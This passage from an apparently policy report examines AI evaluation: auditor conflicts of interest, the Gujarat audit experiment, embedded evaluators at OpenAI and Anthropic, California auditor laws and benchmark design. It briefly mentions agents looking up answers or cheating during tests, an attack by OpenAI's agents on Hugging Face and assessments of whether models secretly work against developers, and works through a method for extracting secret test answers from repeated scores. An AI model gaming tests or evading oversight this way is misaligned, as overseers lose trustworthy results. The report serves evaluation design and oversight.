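However, outsiders can get close. xAI, founded in 2023, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with the same score as o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. xAI had a lot of capital and a very short record, so capital seems to matter more than a long record for catching up. Open models aren't far behind either. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) find an average gap of 8 points since January 2026, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Their previous estimate of the lag, from October 2025, was three months, so the gap isn't closing.

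A buyer who can wait four months will often have an open alternative to a closed model. That limits what the leading developers can charge, even if no outsider ever gets the highest score. But it doesn't help a company sell to a customer who insists on the best available model or a long evaluation record.

### The record or the better model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have long records and also make very good models, so their success alone can't show which of the two helped them. A researcher could try to separate the two with a simple equation:

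outcome = *a* × capability + *b* × record + other factors

The outcome might be a sale, an investment or the number of days a government review takes. If *b* is clearly positive, a record helps even when capability is the same. Suppose an established developer passes a review in 30 days and a newcomer in 60. If their models are equally capable, the record may explain the difference, but the comparison is weak evidence of this if the established developer's model is also safer or simpler to test.

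The necessary data doesn't exist in public, but several organisations could produce it:

- LMArena could publish every private score, then rate each chosen version again using only votes from after its release. The average drop would show how much of the original lead was luck.
- Government testers could publish the date of each submission and decision, along with the model's scores and the number of earlier reviews its developer had been through.
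- The AI Office could send a random sample of models exempted under the reference-model rule to outside evaluators. If they found serious risks that the developers had missed, the exemption would be too generous.
- A purchasing office could have two panels assess the same product, with only one of them knowing the supplier's name and history.

A positive *b* wouldn't prove that the advantage was unfair. A developer whose past safety claims held up under outside testing has earned some trust, and a regulator should take that into account. The advantage is justified to the extent that, among models with similar test results, a good record predicts fewer later problems. An advantage gained from private tries isn't justified, because the part of a score that comes from luck doesn't predict anything about the model.

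There are so few frontier developers that even complete data on government reviews would leave a wide margin of error. The purchasing experiment is more promising because an office can repeat it with many products and panels without waiting for new developers to appear.

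## Who audits, who pays and what access auditors get

A developer's good evaluation record means little if the outsiders who tested its models had something to lose by reporting a bad result. Private auditors in most industries have this conflict of interest, because the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one next time. An honest auditor risks losing the client, and a reputation for leniency attracts more clients. These incentives can favor lenient auditors even if no one offers a bribe or asks for a false report.

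Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI auditing to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, who says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

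Refusing a fee doesn't remove an evaluator's conflict of interest, because the evaluator also needs access. METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

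### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested a remedy for this conflict on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, but nobody has tested one on AI developers. Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. For the plants in the study, a private firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the state's pollution board. The plant chose and paid the firm.

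The board could strip dishonest auditors of their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

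- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

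Near the end, the researchers also re-checked some of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a pollutant below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Honest reports posed the greatest risk to those plants, because the board reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

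In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Those firms reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each part needs the others. Without re-checks, a better-paid auditor could still take bribes. Without random assignment, auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment, in turn, achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. Non-experimental data from the study suggest that the accuracy bonus also helped. Roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit in each of the two years, and the new system had no clear effect on that share.

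### Which parts could work for AI

A central funding pool would be the easiest part to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. The sums are small by the industry's standards. According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used $400,000 worth of tokens. Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year in May 2026. A 0.01% levy on that amount would raise $4.7 million a year, enough to cover the tokens for 11 such investigations.

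Random assignment of evaluators would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same routine work. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and METR, one of them, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If only four or five evaluators qualified, a developer would soon meet each of them again and could obstruct the ones it disliked. It could also reasonably object to giving a randomly chosen organisation with weak security access to its unreleased models, so a regulator would have to vet evaluators before adding them to the pool. Even with a small pool, though, random assignment would stop a developer from dropping an evaluator that reported unfavourable results.

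AI models are in one respect easier to re-check than factories. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, but a saved checkpoint stays the same, so a second evaluator can repeat a test on the same model if it can confirm that it has the right one. However, the colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, while evaluators of dangerous capabilities have no shared standard for either. If two evaluators get different results, one may have been lenient, the other may have found a better prompt, or the difference may be due to chance.

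A re-check of a dangerous ability would be most informative if a second team got the model to complete an attack that the auditor had reported it could not, because this would show that the report was wrong. If both teams fail, they may have missed the same thing.

AI evaluators would also need more frequent re-checks. An audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 plants a year. If it lied about all 15 and each audit had an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that at least one false report would be re-checked is 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵). For an AI evaluator that lied about all of its three assignments a year, the chance would be 49%. To raise that to 95%, a regulator would have to re-check about 63% of the evaluator's assignments.

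The accuracy bonus would transfer worst to AI evaluation, because it needs a trustworthy measurement to check the auditor's against. Paying AI evaluators to match a re-checker would encourage both to use the same ordinary methods, and would penalise an evaluator that discovered an ability nobody expected. A bonus for finding dangerous abilities that a second team confirms would suit a closing gate better, though it would reward evaluators for looking only for such abilities.

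Honest audits might also change less in AI than they did in Gujarat. Plants there cut their pollution because the board could fine or close them. An American developer with a bad audit usually faces no such penalty, since the federal review before release is voluntary and California's SB 53 enforces only the promises that developers write themselves.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor with no conflict of interest can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have secure access to confidential material such as model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

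| Level | Access | What auditors take on trust | Conclusions | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | About what the best outside assessments get now | Much of what the company tells them | Mainly about one particular system | Possible today |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information | Less of what the company tells them | About risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
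| AAL-3 | Wider access to systems and internal processes | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | About the full range of relevant risks, with more confidence | Not yet possible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect any deception that matters | Nothing important that depends on the company's honesty | That the company has not materially deceived the auditors | Not yet possible |

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models can take over a corporate network without human help. At AAL-1, an auditor could test the model it received and report that this model failed to take over a network, but it would have to trust the developer that no stronger version was in use inside the company. At AAL-2, it could read internal test results and interview the people who ran the tests, which would make a stronger version harder to hide. At AAL-3, it might examine the company's training and computing records directly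 instead of relying on what staff said. It could rule out falsification of those records only at AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general, so for now anyone who relies on an audit also relies on the developer's honesty. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. The paper therefore proposes that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change.

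The paper has more than 40 contributors, including staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that would probably get some of the work if developers had to be audited. They also propose restrictions on auditors, who would have to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as a board supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

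### Resources that last

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions for a single evaluation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what it requires:

- Technical access, which means at least the freedom to put any question to the model and ideally access to its internals.
- Enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests.
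- Enough time for a thorough assessment.
- Control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

The standard also covers openness about methods. An evaluator could meet all these conditions once and still be unable to test the developer's next model. Adan and colleagues therefore ask who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access that an evaluation depends on, and whether the provider can withdraw them.

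A study of 12 evaluation projects concerned with Africa found that the power to design an evaluation never brought more than partial independence when someone else controlled the resources. It found a similar division between design and control of resources in three joint exercises by government AI institutes from ten members of an international network. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no public record of it running a model.

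This result follows partly from how the researchers define independence. Their definition includes the ability to keep testing without a provider's approval, so an evaluator that relies on a provider will nearly always fail to qualify. The researchers also studied only the 12 projects with enough public documentation. The distinction is still useful, because an evaluator with full editorial freedom can lose its access the following year.

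Adan and colleagues count philanthropic grants as resources that the evaluator controls, at least until the money runs out, but treat credits from a developer as only partly under its control. This distinction helps in judging METR. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). OpenAI paid for the $400,000 of tokens for the Hugging Face investigation, which is less than 1% of the $71 million. METR could probably have afforded the tokens itself, but it would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see the internal records.

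### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators can see training and internal use, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began, so they may find problems long before release tests would.

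Anthropic chose staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and acknowledged that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to pay for their own pilot projects.

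On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will see selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data and records of flagged behaviour.
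- METR will make two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their initial training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help debug and align them.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish them. If Goodfire later judged the safety of a model it had helped fix, it would be reviewing its own work. American law restricts what other services financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

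All four assignments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. As ITPro describes them, none would check OpenAI's judgement of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as its Critical level for hacking. The assessors may still see relevant evidence, because OpenAI promises them access to material such as model checkpoints, source code and evaluation data where an assessment needs it.

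Access to people is more limited. Apollo Research says its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

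More than 200 researchers and evaluators had asked for much more in an open letter in September. They wanted companies to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as their own safety employees, and leave the evaluators full editorial control. OpenAI's programme meets the first request but falls short of the second because it restricts conversations and Slack. These restrictions matter because testers usually have to know what to look for, and employees are the most likely to know which tests the company hasn't run.

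The voluntary White House accord of September doesn't fill these gaps. OpenAI cites it as one reason for its programme, but the accord leaves each company to arrange its own outside audits. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that the accord contains no duty to notify regulators and no reporting deadlines.

### The OpenAI dismissals

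About six weeks before OpenAI announced its assessors, a dispute arose over how its employees dealt with outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn of 2026, and a spokesperson said this was for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this description and pointed to its continuing work with independent safety organisations.

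Both accounts could be partly true. The employees may have shared information that OpenAI's policy protected, and done so because the evaluators needed it. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages and the policy.

Whatever happened, the dispute could make other employees more careful about talking to evaluators. OpenAI's list of pre-approved contacts may help the people on it, who now know they have permission. But OpenAI decides who is on the list, and employees who aren't on it have more reason to stay silent. Companies need to protect trade secrets and security details, but they could do this by restricting what evaluators may disclose instead of whom they talk to. Anthropic proposed something similar for federal law in June. Its draft would forbid evaluators to reveal confidential information but otherwise generally let them publish what they wanted, including criticism of the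 developer's conduct during the review.

### California's laws and the November report

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 provides for official standards that auditors can use. It also provides for a higher status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors able to judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum.

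The version of SB 813 analyzed in July by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 813*, 2026) would have a seven-member commission write the standards. Two members would come from businesses that develop or use AI, and the others would include an academic, a representative of workers and the attorney general. An auditor could lose its registration for conflicts of interest or for misrepresentations in its reports. But a developer would not be liable merely for failing to meet a standard.

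The two laws regulate auditors but do not require every frontier developer to hire one, so a developer that expects a bad result can still avoid an audit. Illinois is also working on outside assessment in SB 315, and CNBC reports that lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards verification organisations like California's. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would also use such organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813 and helped draft language for the federal bill, argues that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on the laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

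*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents a report, published on 18 November, in which four experts advise California on what to do next. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown. *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an 85-page plan meant partly to ensure that audits are more than "regulatory theater".

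CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists recommendations on auditor independence. The state would license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or lacked expertise. It would consider having officials assign auditors to evaluations instead of letting companies choose them. It would also extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

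If officials assigned auditors, California would come close to the first part of the Gujarat reform. The report is less clear about payment. It recommends a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, rather than to a pool for auditors. The surcharge would also make a thorough audit more expensive than a quick one. The state could avoid this by charging developers according to their revenue and paying the auditors itself.

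Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. Gujarat's audits before the reform support his warning, because they were compulsory and many were worthless. But the reformed audits, also compulsory, were far more accurate.

### Government testers

Government testers don't need developers' fees, and developers can't replace them with a friendlier agency. But a government tester can still lack money, access or the freedom to publish, and politicians may put pressure on it. According to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, has several of these problems.

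CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Delo gives higher figures for both, $15 million and nearly $90 million, or a ratio of about a sixth. If every re-check of a private evaluator's work used as many tokens as METR's Hugging Face investigation, $10 million would cover 25 re-checks and leave nothing for staff. CAISI also depends on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, so it is weak on two of the conditions in AEF-1.

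The centre has also stopped publishing its research, including its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Without published results, disputes such as the one over Claude Fable 5 are harder to settle. The centre may still give officials accurate advice, but buyers, investors and other evaluators can't use its unpublished results or check them for mistakes.

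CAISSI has had no permanent head for months. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

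The Associated Press doesn't report that anyone has altered a finding, but a damaging result would also embarrass the administration, because the White House has praised the industry for policing itself. A larger budget would let CAISI run more tests but wouldn't remove that pressure. Political interference would be easier to notice if the law required CAISI to publish results on a fixed schedule, leaving out only security-sensitive details.

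## Test designs that keep scores informative

Even a well-funded, independent auditor will report a misleading score if the model was trained on the test questions. The usual protection is a holdout, a set of test items that developers never receive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which benchmark owners publish some questions for practice, restrict access to the rest, and often replace questions over time.

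*CoEval* (2026) tested how well a holdout can reveal memorisation. The researchers trained a very small model on 200 public science questions until it got all of them right. It then scored 74% on 100 new questions testing the same ability. Part of this 26-point drop occurred because the new questions were harder. Before the training, the model had scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the new ones. That difference accounts for about 10 points of the drop and leaves roughly 16 for memorisation. On the public questions alone, the trained model would have ranked above GPT-4o mini, which is far more capable.

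A benchmark owner can make this comparison more reliable by writing one pool of questions and splitting it at random into a public half and a secret half. A model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it.

Even secret questions become less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, which uses the answers of many models to estimate how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Many of the biology tasks they examined were no longer informative, but a harder group still separated the models. A test's owner can use such estimates to decide which questions to retire. The owner should keep some old questions in each new version, because otherwise a fall in score from 60% to 55% could mean a worse model or a harder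 test.

Even new test questions may contain material a model has already seen. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) regularly collects new text and measures how well models predict it, but warns that a recent publication date doesn't prove the text is new to a model. Text on a new web page may have been copied from an older one.

### A simulated market for benchmarks

Secrecy may also change which abilities a benchmark rewards. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explore this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by simulating six developers, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The developers, funders and regulator are played by language models in some runs and follow simple rules in others. The customers always follow rules.

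Each month the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator publishes each developer's best score so far on up to 13 benchmarks. Customers choose developers and funders invest partly on the basis of these scores. The regulator responds to accidents with measures ranging from voluntary commitments to sanctions. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in one month after a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit five months later, and by the end of the run the developer had recovered to about 68% of the market.

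Every simulated developer has a level in each of six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these levels plus some noise. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted average of these levels, but its weights reflect what the customers need. The gap is the score minus the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark. If the gap is positive, those customers are less satisfied than the score would suggest.

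Dave and colleagues compared a market where all the benchmarks were public with one where all were private. In the private market, scores came out three months late, and the secret items weighted the six abilities somewhat differently from the public ones. When language models made the decisions, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks, but it widened on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning in all ten repetitions. In 50 rule-based repetitions, the average gap narrowed on nine benchmarks, and the direction of change was the same as in the language-model runs on 12 of the 13.

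A made-up example with two abilities shows how the gap can move either way. A developer's model has a level of 80 in reasoning and 50 in knowledge. The public items give 70% of the weight to a benchmark's main ability, while the secret items weight both abilities equally.

| Benchmark | Public score | Secret score | Customer satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (mainly knowledge) | 59 | 65 | 55 | Widens from 4 to 10 |
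| Logic (mainly reasoning) | 71 | 65 | 60 | Narrows from 11 to 5 |

Both columns show the same model. On the medical benchmark, the secret items give more credit for reasoning, which is the model's strength, so its score rises although doctors find it no more useful. The gap for Clinical Reasoning widened in the simulation for this reason. That benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge, but the developers had become better at reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it more.

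In this simulation, the narrowing comes from the change in weights and hardly at all from secrecy. When Dave and colleagues made the benchmarks private but kept the weights the same, each gap widened in 40–70% of the repetitions, which is close to chance. In the rule-based runs, scoring the same models with different weights accounted for 93–96% of the effect, and the developers barely changed what they built. Because the simulation treats memorisation as part of the difference in weights, it can't show how much a real holdout would reduce memorisation.

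Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test and don't claim to predict any real market. The results depend on choices such as the benchmark weights, which they set themselves. When they added a benchmark of specialist expertise at the start, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs, but Instruction Following still always did. When they counted only customers who care mainly about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. Nobody can check these results against a real market, because no one can observe developers' true abilities or run the same market twice with different secrecy rules. The simulation also leaves out buyers who run their own trials and developers' internal tests for dangerous abilities, so it is more relevant to leaderboards than to closing gates.

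One hypothesis is that secret items favour abilities in which current models are already strong. The owner of a real benchmark could test this fairly cheaply by having experts label the abilities that each public and secret item needs, then comparing the two sets.

### DualChem and who can check a secret test

The US government now has a holdout test for chemistry called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes its 600 questions, which the testing company Scale AI built with CAISSI. They concern dual-use chemistry, such as a process that could make either a useful material or a harmful one. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

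Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale also checked whether models recognised dangerous questions. Their severity ratings differed significantly from the experts', and they usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use. DualChem therefore gives the government some information about models' safeguards as well as their ability.

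Max Fenkell, Scale's head of global policy, says models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale keeps its data private. This makes the questions hard to memorise but also hard to correct. A top score of 67% on DualChem could mean that the chemistry is difficult or that some of the official answers are wrong, and developers who suspect wrong answers can't check. FrontierMath's owner needed several rounds of review to find that test's errors. Scale and CAISSI can review DualChem in the same way, but Scale sells evaluation services and has a reputation to protect, and CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

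Like a federal agency's private trials, DualChem depends partly on developers' promises not to train on the questions, unless Scale runs the models itself.

A benchmark owner can keep the questions secret and still publish the procedure. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, has a private test set, a public leaderboard and published examples that aren't part of the test. An owner could also publish the scoring rules, the instructions given to question writers and the rate at which reviewers disagreed about the answers. Published examples are weak evidence of the test's quality, though, because the owner can choose the best ones.

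Retired questions would be better evidence if the owner picked them at random. If DualChem retired and published 100 questions a year and outside chemists found 10 faulty ones, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 5% to 18%. If some questions are too dangerous to publish, chemists with security clearances could review a random sample and publish only the number of errors.

### Limits on attempts

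Secret questions can leak through the scores alone. Imagine a test with 600 yes-or-no questions that reports a total after each submission. A developer who knows no chemistry submits 100 sets of random answers. Whenever a set scores below 300, the developer reverses every answer in it, so all 100 sets are now slightly better than chance. The developer then takes the majority answer to each question. The expected score of this combined set is about

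Φ(0.8 × √(100 ÷ 600)) ≈ 63%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On new questions it would score 50%. With only ten submissions, the same trick would reach about 54%.

Developers normally submit models rather than lists of answers, so real tests leak much more slowly. But a developer that keeps whichever training changes raise its score does something similar. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that steady efforts to improve on a popular benchmark can overfit models to it, even when everyone acts in good faith.

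A test's owner can limit the number of submissions and publish every result, as Singh and colleagues proposed for LMArena. Publishing every result would also expose a developer that reported only its lowest score to stay below a danger threshold. These rules deprive honest developers of some useful feedback and may discourage them from testing unfinished models. A developer can also evade the rules by submitting through a partner company or rehearsing on a private copy of the test.

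A cap on a developer's submissions shouldn't also cap how often an evaluator lets the model try each dangerous task, since attackers can retry.

### Fixed harnesses and run records

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents could choose the next experiment in 20 unpublished cases from real laboratory records. Each agent worked in its own developer's harness. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus about 35. With a ten-minute limit, Astra might have scored much higher than Opus.

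Fixing the harness and budget prevents a developer from gaining an advantage from better software or more computing time. But the evaluator's choice of budget then partly determines which model wins, and an old harness may handicap new models, as ARC Prize's did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can reduce both problems by publishing scores at several budgets and adding a run with the best harness available. This multiplies the cost of testing, but the run with the best harness is worth paying for when the ability is dangerous, since a serious attacker won't use the standard harness.

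Evaluators also need to know whether an agent looked up its answers during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) discusses this as "search-time contamination". To catch it, an evaluator has to save a full record of each run, including every command the agent ran and every page it opened, and someone has to read that record.

Reading every run takes a lot of time, but reviewers can learn a lot from a sample. If they read 60 randomly chosen successful runs and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all successful runs involved cheating they would have recognised. In a test for dangerous abilities, they should read failed runs too, because a model that has the ability can still fail if a tool breaks or it refuses the task.

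Record review can miss problems, because an agent that has memorised an answer may leave no trace and reviewers may not recognise a trick they haven't seen before. The evaluator should also decide in advance how to score cheating, since METR's estimate for Sol changed so much depending on that choice.

### Error bars

An error bar is useful only if readers know which kind of chance it covers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological abilities of AI models, reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for an unreleased OpenAI model on its Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the luck of which questions ended up in the test gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points:

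1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 322) ≈ 0.055

SecureBio's margin is far too small to include variation from the choice of questions, so it presumably covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. That margin is right for predicting the model's score on a repeat of the same test, but a regulator who wants to know how well the model handles virology problems in general needs a wider margin that accounts for the choice of questions. For a DualChem score of 67%, the wider margin would be about 4 points.

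Evaluators can also miss real differences when they compare error bars. On LabBench, the 95% intervals for Astra (34–48%) and Grok 4.7 (23–37%) overlap, but both agents did the same 20 tasks, so an evaluator can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task. This reduces the noise from tasks that are hard for every agent, and it needs no new runs.

Neither kind of error bar covers contamination or a faulty answer key.

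### Thresholds set before the results

Anyone who sees a score before choosing the threshold can set the threshold above or below it to get the result they want. Medical researchers prevent this by publicly registering, before a trial starts, how they will judge it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, an experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. They registered the trial before the participants began, and the statistical plan before the analysts knew who had used AI.

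The researchers still changed some of the criteria. On the second day, they added an easier standard for the first task because few participants had met the original one. After the laboratory work ended, they cut the amount of virus required for success in another task to a fifth of the original, because of limits on the materials they had provided. They didn't yet know which participants had used AI, so they couldn't pick a change that favoured one group.

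A developer that tests its own model has no such protection, because it knows whose result it is changing. It can at least publish each change with a date and a reason, and report the result under both the old and the new threshold. The main drawback is that a badly chosen threshold is embarrassing to correct. Registration also fails if the developer first runs the test privately and then registers a threshold it knows the model will meet, so a register of thresholds needs a record of all earlier runs.

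### Checking scores against outcomes

Outcome validation means comparing test scores with what happens when people use the model for the work that the test is supposed to represent.

Some benchmarks take their answers from real experiments, which partly helps keep scores informative. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, 99 problems based on published drug research. A model is given the evidence researchers had at some point in their project and earns credit according to how close its predictions come to later measurements. GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the credit overall. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports that the model earned 95.4% for reconstructing molecules but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting their properties, which are closer to the decisions a chemist makes.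 OpenAI cautions that the scores don't show that models improve laboratory decisions, and that the models may have seen the published sources.

Hong and colleagues directly tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without human guidance. The tasks represented steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

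Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts had predicted 27%, and experienced forecasters had predicted 12%. Models of that generation already did very well on biology tests.

On-screen tests had given a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the people using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the latest models scored 55–61%, beginners with AI 28%, and leading experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Much of the models' ability was lost when a beginner had to ask the questions and judge the answers.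 In the laboratory, participants also had to carry out the work by hand.

Lack of manual skill wasn't the only obstacle. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the trial report, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a similar conclusion from the participants' conversations with the models. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, so the trial's result may not hold for current models. But the accuracy of advice is itself a test score, and nobody has shown that better advice helps more beginners complete the laboratory work.

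The trial doesn't rule out that even the 2025 models helped. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but with so few successes they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

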